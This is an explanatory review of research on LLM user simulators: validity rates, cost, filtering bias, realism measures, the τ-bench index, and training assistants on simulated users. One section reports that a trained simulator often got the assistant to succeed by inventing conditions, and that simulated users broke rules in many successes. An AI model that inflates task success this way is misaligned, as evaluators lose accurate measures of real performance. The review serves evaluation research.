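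A 30-point swing is larger than the 18.4-point gap between UserLM-2.0 and its checkpoint. A swing that large is unlikely in Gul and colleagues' test, where the simulated user sends at most six messages and doesn't have to work through lists of options in order. A different assistant is also unlikely to make a prompted simulator sound human. But it could well affect coverage and termination, and UserLM-2.0's validity rate could fall the most, because it was trained in conversations with Qwen3.5-9B. A fairer comparison would pair every simulator with several assistants, including one that answers badly, and report the lowest rate as well as the average.

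### The cost of a valid conversation

If a simulator's validity rate is $V$, an evaluator needs $1/V$ attempts on average for each valid conversation. That is about 2 for UserLM-2.0, 7 for SFTUser-14B, 15 for GPT-5.6-Sol and over 300 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cost follows directly:

$$\text{cost per valid conversation}=\frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{V}.$$

A hundred valid conversations cost an estimated $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol, nearly 1,900 times as much. Most of this difference comes from price. Working backwards from the formula, a hundred attempts cost about 5 cents with UserLM-2.0 and $13.75 with GPT-5.6-Sol, or 270 times as much. UserLM-2.0's higher validity rate accounts for the remaining factor of seven. Its price is also approximate, because Gul and colleagues estimated the cost of fine-tuned simulators from what their base models cost to run.

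These figures cover only the simulator. The evaluator also has to pay for the assistant's replies, the judges and the detectors, including on failed attempts. Suppose these add 5 cents per attempt. A hundred valid conversations would then cost about $11 with UserLM-2.0, $39 with UserLM-8B and $280 with GPT-5.6-Sol. UserLM-2.0's advantage over GPT-5.6-Sol shrinks to about 26-fold, but its advantage over UserLM-8B grows from about 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold. It grows because the two UserLM simulators are almost equally cheap, and a lower validity rate means paying for everything else more often.

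The average of $1/V$ attempts also assumes that the evaluator doesn't mind which tasks the valid conversations come from. Getting one for every task takes more attempts on average, because the extra attempts on hard tasks far outnumber those saved on easy ones. Based on the validity rates for each number of sub-goals, UserLM-2.0 needs at least 2.8 attempts per task instead of 2.2, and SFTUser-14B needs at least 35 instead of 7.

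Jain and Sandhu instead propose choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches a required level of fidelity. If the requirement is 84%, that is Gemma-31B, at 1.75 cents per conversation. At 86% it is Gemini-3.5-Flash, at 5.58 cents, and at 75% it is GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.63 cents. Three of the seven simulators, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, are never the right choice because another is both cheaper and more faithful.

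Choosing by cost per valid conversation would always favor GPT-4.1-mini, at about 0.8 cents against 2.1 for Gemma-31B. The two rules suit different situations. Cost per valid conversation works for an evaluator who tests every conversation and discards the failures. A developer who trains on all the conversations can't discard the failures, so the harm from a quarter of the conversations being bad may outweigh the savings.

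### Keeping only the valid conversations

Discarding the failures seems to make a weak simulator as good as a strong one, only slower. It doesn't, because the conversations that pass come mostly from easy tasks:

| Sub-goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test's tasks | 10% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| Share of UserLM-2.0's valid conversations | 20% | 27% | 18% | 12% | 13% | 9% | 2% |
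| Share of SFTUser-14B's valid conversations | 40% | 39% | 11% | 4% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Tasks with one or two sub-goals make up about a quarter of the test, but they account for nearly half of the conversations UserLM-2.0 contributes and four-fifths of those from SFTUser-14B.

Suppose an assistant completes 90% of tasks that have one sub-goal, and its completion rate falls by ten percentage points with each additional sub-goal, to 30% at seven. Its true score on these 2,000 tasks would be 61%. Measured only on valid conversations, the same assistant would score about 70% with UserLM-2.0 and 80% with SFTUser-14B.

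An evaluator can correct this by averaging the assistant's scores separately for each number of sub-goals, then combining the averages with the weights of the original test. In this example, the correction brings the score back to 61% with either simulator. But it relies on only a handful of conversations for the hard tasks. UserLM-2.0 has 15 valid conversations with seven sub-goals, and SFTUser-14B has one, which is too few to be informative however it is weighted.

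The alternative is to spend more attempts on the hard tasks. The same bias has appeared in training data made by having models write solutions to maths problems and keeping only the correct ones. *DART-Math* (2024) found that one such dataset was missing more than half of the hardest problems, although these were the largest group in the original set. With enough attempts, the models tested in the paper could solve over 99% of the problems in a similar set.

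*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to ration the attempts, in which every problem gets two, those without a correct solution get ten more, and those still without one get another hundred. The last round would matter a great deal for user simulators. If every task with seven sub-goals had UserLM-2.0's average rate of 12.6%, about 76% would have no valid conversation after the first round and 20% after the second, but practically all would have one after the third. With SFTUser-14B, about 40% would still have none after all 112 attempts.

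Repeated attempts at a task make it more likely that the validity test will wrongly accept an invalid conversation. This risk is smaller in mathematics, where a program can compare the answer with the correct one. If the test wrongly accepts 1% of invalid conversations, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred invalid attempts will pass. The hardest tasks get the most attempts, so the conversations accepted for them are the most likely to be invalid, and it is worth having people read those first.

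A stricter test would let fewer mistakes through, but it could also discard most of the good conversations. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a model replay real people's work sessions, such as building a web app or designing a logo. They spoiled some of the replays, for example by changing the user's goal, removing requirements or switching to another language. They then scored all the replays with several published methods and one of their own.

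With the best score, a threshold that let through 5% of the spoiled replays kept only 10% of the unspoiled ones. Spoiling a replay usually lowered its score, so the score did respond to the faults. But scores also vary between sessions, and a spoiled replay of a short, simple session can score higher than an unspoiled replay of a long one. A single threshold for all tasks therefore favours easy tasks a second time. Comparing each conversation with others on the same task would avoid some of this bias.

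Those figures may be a little too pessimistic, since some of the unspoiled replays had real faults and deserved to be discarded. In one, the real user had chosen to make videos about alternate history, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries and had the assistant design a logo for them. Real users' own sessions did much better under an equally strict threshold, which kept 68% of them.

Within a task, the filter can remove some of the assistant's worst performances. If the assistant gives the dinner host a useless menu, the host may repeat the request word for word, and the conversation then fails on quality. If the menu is good, the host moves on to the shopping list and the conversation passes. Neither weighting nor extra attempts corrects for this, because it can happen even when every task has the same number of valid conversations. An evaluator can look for it by comparing the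 assistant's scores on the kept and discarded conversations for each task, and by reading the discarded ones where the scores differ most.

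## Checking validity rates against real users

A simulator that repeats one convincing conversation every time it runs a task can have a validity rate of 100% and still be a poor test. If an assistant ran the dinner task a hundred times, the host would mention the coeliac guest in the second message every time. The assistant would never have to deal with a host who remembers the guest only after the shopping list is finished.

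The discriminators that Gul and colleagues use can't detect this repetition, because they learn from only one simulated conversation per task. WildChat also has only one real conversation per task, so evaluators have no human standard for how much conversations on the same task should vary. They can still compare whole collections of conversations.

### Eight measures of a population

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, built a framework called realsim to do this. They selected about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-1M, in which the user spent at least four messages on a single task. The tasks cover 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. A language model summarised each task, and seven simulators attempted it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The researchers then compared the real and simulated users on eight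 dimensions:

- Two concern what users do: the intent of each message, such as asking for information or for a piece of text, and the feedback they give the assistant.
- Three concern what users bring to the conversation: the emotions they express, the personal details they reveal, and what they seem to know about the subject.
- Three concern how they write: length, language (readability and range of vocabulary), and grammatical errors.

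For dimensions with categories, such as feedback, the measure is the total variation distance. If real users fall into category $k$ with frequency $p_k$ and simulated users with frequency $q_k$, it is

$$\frac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k|.$$

Suppose 70% of real messages contain no feedback, 20% complain and 10% praise, while the simulator's figures are 40%, 10% and 50%. The distance is half the sum of the differences (30 + 10 + 40), or 40 points, so 40% of simulated messages would have to change category to match the real ones. For numbers such as message counts, Liu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which simulated conversations would have to grow or shrink to match the real ones.

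| Simulator | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Personal details | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8B | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 1.52 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 0.91 | 268 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific persona | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 | 0.70 | 373 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 1.98 | 510 |
| GPT-5.2, specific persona | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 1.23 | 1,951 |

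Lower values are better in every column. GPT-4o-mini with a generic persona averaged 7.01 messages per conversation, the same as real users, but its distance is 0.91 because its conversation lengths are spread differently around that average.

UserLM-8B comes closest to real users on most of these measures. This is partly because its developers trained it on WildChat, which Liu and colleagues expected to give it an advantage. However, its vocabulary is much narrower than that of real users. It scores 21 for lexical diversity, compared with 59 for real users and more than 110 for every prompted simulator.

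How much UserLM-8B writes depends heavily on how the evaluator runs it. In realsim it wrote 90 words per conversation, while people wrote 150. Liu and colleagues rejected any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, as the model's developers advised, which probably explains the short conversations. In the validity test it used a median of 204 words for each sub-goal it expressed, six times as many as people did.

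Specific personas can make single conversations more convincing but the population of conversations less so. A persona such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes gives the simulated user a plausible life. But simulators with such personas talked about that life far more than real users do, and their distance on personal details rose by 28 to 34 points. A judge reading any one of these conversations would have no reason to object, because some real people do explain their circumstances.

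A simulator can also match real users overall and still get individual subjects wrong. UserLM-8B's overall distance on emotion is only 3.0, but real users express more sadness when they write songs and poems than when they think up brand names, and UserLM-8B doesn't reproduce this difference. When Liu and colleagues correlated emotions across the 16 subjects, UserLM-8B had the lowest score of the seven simulators. An evaluator who tests an assistant for songwriters therefore needs to compare the simulator with real users on songwriting specifically.

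These distances can't replace a validity rate, because they don't identify which conversations to discard and none of the eight dimensions measures whether the user pursued its goal to the end. GPT-5.2 with a specific persona was closer to real users on emotion than any other simulator, but it wrote about 2,100 words per conversation.

### A shop assistant that misunderstands

Evaluators use simulators to test assistants that the simulators have not encountered before, and some of those assistants will be bad. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a dataset around this problem. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes through a chat interface, which produced 4,146 conversations. A fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched the catalogue with incomplete product information. After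 each task, the shoppers reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. Reported frustration averaged 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one.

The researchers ran three tests on three simulators. The first simulator had only a prompt, the second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on the shoppers' messages.

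The first test compares populations, much as realsim does. The simulators with access to real conversations resembled people more closely than the prompted one did on the large majority of measures. Most of the remaining differences between these simulators and people were too large to be due to chance, whereas two separate groups of real shoppers were statistically indistinguishable from each other.

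All three simulators failed the second test, which uses a discriminator. Their conversations averaged 0.004 on a scale where 1 means certainly human. Even a simple classifier based only on which words and word pairs occurred was right 92% of the time.

That result depends on which conversations the discriminator was trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained a discriminator only on real conversations and those of the prompted simulator, it gave the fine-tuned simulator's conversations an average score of 0.963. A version trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations gave them an average of 0.000. With a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned simulator would nearly always pass the naturalness condition with the first discriminator and never with the second. A naturalness pass rate therefore means little unless the evaluator states which simulators the discriminator was trained on.

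The third test, counterfactual validation, measures how a simulator behaves with an assistant unlike any in its data. Meshi and colleagues gave the two data-driven simulators only conversations with the good assistant and then had them talk to the bad one. Both became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically, although it was instructed to leave if it became too annoyed.

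The discriminator recognised these simulators almost every time, so a validity test that relied on it would have rejected nearly all of these conversations. But a simulated shopper can evidently use the wrong words and still react to bad service roughly as people do, and the reaction probably matters more for testing a shop assistant.

The evidence for realistic reactions is weaker than it looks, though. A model judge rated how frustrated the simulated users were, but its ratings of real shoppers had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. Other people who read the conversations did no better, but they agreed well with the judge, so the judge measures how frustrated a user appears to an outsider. The drop in accepted recommendations among real shoppers was also small enough that it could be due to chance. Finally, the study tested only one kind of bad assistant, which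 made irrelevant suggestions. A simulator that reacts plausibly to those might not react plausibly to an assistant that is long-winded or keeps repeating itself.

Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with the same assistant, so its validity rate doesn't measure how well it would work with a different one. They name robustness to weak and inconsistent assistants as a next step.

### 451 people on τ-bench

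Both comparisons cover how users behave. In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues also compared how often the assistant succeeded with people and with simulators, since both had the same tasks and the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

The 451 participants were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. A side panel showed each of them a customer's situation, such as needing a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. They played that customer in a chat with the assistant, typed a command when they thought the task was over, and filled in a survey about the assistant. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. GPT-5 then screened the conversations, and the researchers kept only those it accepted. In a trial on 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled, it accepted 34 of the 40 good ones and 2 of the 11 bad ones. The six good conversations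 it rejected are a concern because a screen like this may remove people who played the customer in an unexpected but realistic way.

The User-Sim Index combines six scores:

$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100\,(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}}{6}.$$

$D_1$ to $D_4$ describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several simple measures, such as the share of messages with at most three words. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

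$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were very short, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. The score depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a small difference in a rare behaviour can lower it a lot. A simulator that complains in 2% of its messages when people complain in 1% gets 67, the same as one that is polite in 60% when people are polite in 30%.

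The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the assistant's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks at that level. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

People score 92.7 when the researchers compare the three groups with each other, so that score is the realistic maximum. The best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

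| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | ECE | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
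| HumanLM-Opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 0.192 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

Most simulators differ from people most in style. On a retail task, the human customer answered a request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number. It finished in three messages, while the person took eight.

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the study with another assistant, Gemini-3.1-Pro, and five of the simulators. The simulators ranked in largely the same order, but GPT-3.5-turbo's calibration error fell from 0.339 to 0.105. This change is hard to interpret because the human conversations in that comparison were still with GPT-5.2, but it suggests that a simulator can distort one assistant's score much more than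 another's.

### Two rankings of UserLM-8B

Of the 27 prompted simulators in the study, 21 have a higher index than UserLM-8B, and another matches it to one decimal place. But in the validity test, 13.0% of UserLM-8B's conversations were valid, compared with at most 6.7% for any prompted simulator.

The contradiction between the two tests is smaller than it looks. Only two simulators, UserLM-8B and HumanLM-Opinion, were included in both, and both tests ranked UserLM-8B above HumanLM-Opinion, which came last. The tests had no prompted models in common. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first on τ-bench and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly in the validity test, but nobody has published a validity rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 or an index for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

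The rest of the disagreement probably comes largely from the tasks. UserLM-8B was trained on WildChat conversations with short, general intents, whereas τ-bench instructions are much longer and include names, order numbers and conditions such as what to accept if the first choice is unavailable. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of all four fine-tuned simulators to trouble with such instructions. UserLM-8B's information score fits this explanation, since it is lower than every prompted simulator's. UserLM-8B averaged 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. A test built on WildChat reveals little of this weakness, because people asking a chatbot for dinner ideas have no order number to give.

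The people used as the reference also differ. WildChat's users brought their own requests to the assistant, while the τ-bench participants were paid to play customers whose problems were described in a side panel. A person who won't lose any money if the refund fails may give up sooner, complain less or borrow phrases from the instructions. A simulator also works from instructions and has no money at stake, so it could look more realistic when compared with paid role-players than with real airline customers.

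Finally, the index and the validity rate measure different things. A sixth of the index is agreement on the survey, which has no counterpart in a validity test. Averaging only the other five scores would put 17 prompted simulators ahead of UserLM-8B instead of 21, so the survey explains only a small part of its position. UserLM-8B does best on reactions to errors, where only two of the other 30 simulators score higher. That score calls for some caution, because the software searches all the user's messages for words like "unacceptable" or "instead" without checking that the assistant had just made a mistake.

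The index also compares averages instead of single conversations, and it has no equivalent of coverage. A customer who forgot half of the task would lower the index only indirectly, through the assistant's success rate.

The τ-bench ranking is more relevant for an airline that wants to test its assistant, while the validity ranking is more relevant for a general chatbot. Putting the same conversations through both tests would show how much of the difference between the rankings comes from the tests themselves. The τ-bench conversations would suit this well because the people in them provide the human reference. However, there are fewer than 500 human conversations for training a discriminator, and some of those would have to be set aside for testing.

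### Realistic users and accurate scores

Evaluators care about realism mainly because they expect it to make an assistant's score more accurate. The τ-bench results offer little support for this. Across the 27 prompted simulators, the average of the four behaviour scores has almost no correlation with calibration error (about 0.03). The clearest example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which behaved less like people than almost any other prompted simulator. Yet the assistant's success rates with it were as close to the rates with human users as the rates for different groups of people were to each other.

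Some of this is noise, since many of the calibration errors differ by less than their margins of error. Mistakes can also cancel out. If a simulated customer makes the task easier by volunteering every detail but sometimes forgets a condition, the success rate may end up about right. Fixing only the forgetting would then make it less accurate. According to Meshi and colleagues' summary, *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) similarly concluded that making a simulator as similar as possible to people doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting how well a system performs.

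Zhou and colleagues tried to improve GPT-5-mini with a prompt, but its realism and accuracy both got worse. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to people's, and it held back slightly more information at the start. But the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. It also used even more dashes. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

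Even the success rate with people is an imperfect standard. In 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, the participants thought the assistant had succeeded. In a third of those marked as successes, they disagreed or saw only partial success. Some participants may not have noticed a wrong booking, but a simulator that reproduces the benchmark's success rate exactly could still be a poor guide to whether customers leave satisfied.

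### What a low validity rate does to a score

In Naous and colleagues' maths and programming conversations, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. The 17-point difference shows that the choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice of assistant. But they have no human success rate for these conversations, so they can't establish that 57.4% is closer to the rate with real users. On τ-bench, where the human rate is known, UserLM-8B had a higher calibration error than GPT-4o as the simulator.

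A validity rate helps here because it limits how far the invalid conversations can distort a score. Let $V$ be the share of conversations that are valid and $S$ the assistant's success rate over all of them. Its success rate on the valid ones must then satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\frac{S-(1-V)}{V}\right)\le S_{\text{valid}}\le\min\left(1,\frac{S}{V}\right).$$

The lower limit assumes that the assistant succeeded in every invalid conversation, and the upper limit that it failed in as many of them as possible. Take an observed score of 57.4%:

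| Validity rate | Possible success rate on valid conversations |
|---|---|
| 13.0% (UserLM-8B) | 0% to 100% |
| 46.2% (UserLM-2.0) | 8% to 100% |
| 80.2% (real users) | 47% to 72% |

These validity rates come from WildChat tasks and may be quite different for maths and programming. But if only 13% of the conversations were valid, an evaluator could infer nothing from the overall score about how the assistant did in them. Even if 46% were valid, the score would hardly narrow the range of possible success rates. An evaluator who has a verdict on each conversation can calculate the success rate on the valid ones directly, but these come mostly from easy tasks.

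### Successes with a faulty user

Zheng and colleagues warn against accepting an assistant's successes at face value. They call a success illusory if the simulated user broke at least one of their 12 rules on the way to it. This happened in 48.1% to 60.6% of successes with ordinary simulators and 33.6% with ARGUS. When they read some of these conversations, they found simulated users who disclosed information too early or gave in as soon as the assistant struggled.

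"Illusory" is too strong a word for the whole group, because many of the violations can't have helped the assistant. For instance, the standard τ-bench simulator broke output-format rules in 11.8% of its retail conversations, but a badly formatted end marker doesn't help the assistant process a refund. To find out whether violations inflate success, one would also need to know how often they occur when the assistant fails. If they occur in half of the failures too, they don't favour the assistant overall.

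Rule violations seem to lower the assistant's success rate on some tasks and raise it on others. The largest Qwen3 model broke far fewer rules with the ARGUS method than with the standard prompt. On retail tasks, the assistant's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% with ARGUS, so the violations there had mostly been lowering it. On airline tasks, it fell from 47.2% to 42.4%.

One comparison of trained simulators does fit the warning well. On MultiWOZ, a set of travel tasks, the assistant succeeded in 67.1% of conversations with a simulator trained to track its goals in text, and in 61.2% with one trained on the ARGUS method. A developer choosing by success rate would have picked the first simulator, but it had the lower behaviour score, and Zheng and colleagues found that it often got the assistant to succeed by inventing conditions.

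Gul and colleagues' validity test would miss many of these faults because it doesn't check for invented conditions. No one applied the 12 rules to real customers either. Some of the 451 participants on τ-bench surely revealed too much or changed their minds. If a third of the assistant's successes with people also involved a violation, ARGUS's 33.6% would be about right and a lower figure would be unrealistic.

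### Getting the order right

An evaluator who only wants to choose between assistants doesn't need accurate scores. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests simulators partly by how well their evaluations agree with people's. It contains 909 conversations on maths and writing tasks and covers 18 assistants. Zhou and colleagues report its finding that simulators given a profile of the user agreed more closely with human evaluations.

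Simulated ratings can show agreement of this kind without being correct. Suppose people rate three assistants 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and simulated users rate them 8, 8.5 and 9. The correlation is perfect, although every simulated rating is too high and the differences are half as large as they should be. The simulator would correctly identify the best assistant, but it would be misleading for deciding whether that assistant is good enough to release.

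A high correlation therefore doesn't imply a high validity rate. If simulated users leave out sub-goals equally often with every assistant, all the scores may drop by a similar amount and the ranking can stay the same. The ranking could change if the faults depend on the assistant, for example if one assistant asks good questions that get the user to supply the missing sub-goals. Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators compare assistants broadly with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

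### Training an assistant on simulated users

Errors in a simulator may do more harm in training than in testing, because the assistant adapts to them. Suh, Raj and colleagues measured the effect on real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained separate copies of one small assistant model with 3 billion parameters, changing only the simulator each copy talked to. Model judges scored the conversations, and those scores were the reward.

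One of the simulators was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another, SFTUser-14B, was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat. It later had a validity rate of 14.1%.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least five messages. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side, the participant picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from there.

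| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the prompted simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

These people detected no improvement from training with the prompted simulator. Yet when that simulator played the user, the model judges' average score for the assistant rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 after training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the same prompted user. A developer who tested both assistants this way would have concluded that they were about equally good, although people preferred one of them.

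With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5, the same order as with people. That comparison favours the assistant that had trained with this simulator, so Suh and colleagues used later WildChat conversations to build a second fine-tuned simulator that neither assistant had trained with. The scores were then 73.0 and 82.8, so the gap was just as large.

This is the best evidence so far that learning from real users' messages makes a simulator more useful, but it also counts against treating the validity rate as a minimum standard. About 86% of SFTUser-14B's conversations were invalid in the later test, and it expressed only 61% of its sub-goals on average. It still helped to train a better assistant than a prompted model did. Perhaps an assistant can learn from a user who wanders off topic or leaves too early, as long as the judges don't penalize the assistant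 for requests that nobody made. The invalid conversations may also have made the training less effective, in which case a simulator with a higher validity rate would do better still. Gul and colleagues haven't published a test of this with UserLM-2.0.

The study can't separate naturalness from fidelity, because the two simulators differ in both, but it does suggest which parts of natural behaviour matter. Suh and colleagues trained more assistants and compared them on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat users. Model judges check each answer against a list of requirements.

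| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompted, 14B | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with a real user's opening message | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Prompted, with varied personas, newer 14B model | 60.0% |
| Prompted, with varied personas, newer 32B model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 75.0% |

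Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. Replacing only the opening message with a real one closed 4.5 points of the 13-point gap between the first row and the fine-tuned 14B model. Varying the personas helped about as much. Using a larger model made little difference for the prompted simulators, but the largest fine-tuned simulator was clearly the best.

WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulators, because its tasks come from the same collection as their training data. Compared with the basic prompted simulator, fine-tuning helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no significant difference to maths or programming. The human study covered only writing, so its 58% might not apply to an assistant for programmers.

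Variety could be a large part of the explanation. Suh and colleagues argue that prompted simulators respond so predictably that the assistant sees only a narrow range of situations in training. If they are right, a simulator that repeated one valid conversation per task would be poor for training despite its 100% validity rate. Suh and colleagues have released their simulators, so other researchers could measure the validity rate and variety of all eight simulators in the table. They could then see which measure better predicts how good the resulting assistant is.
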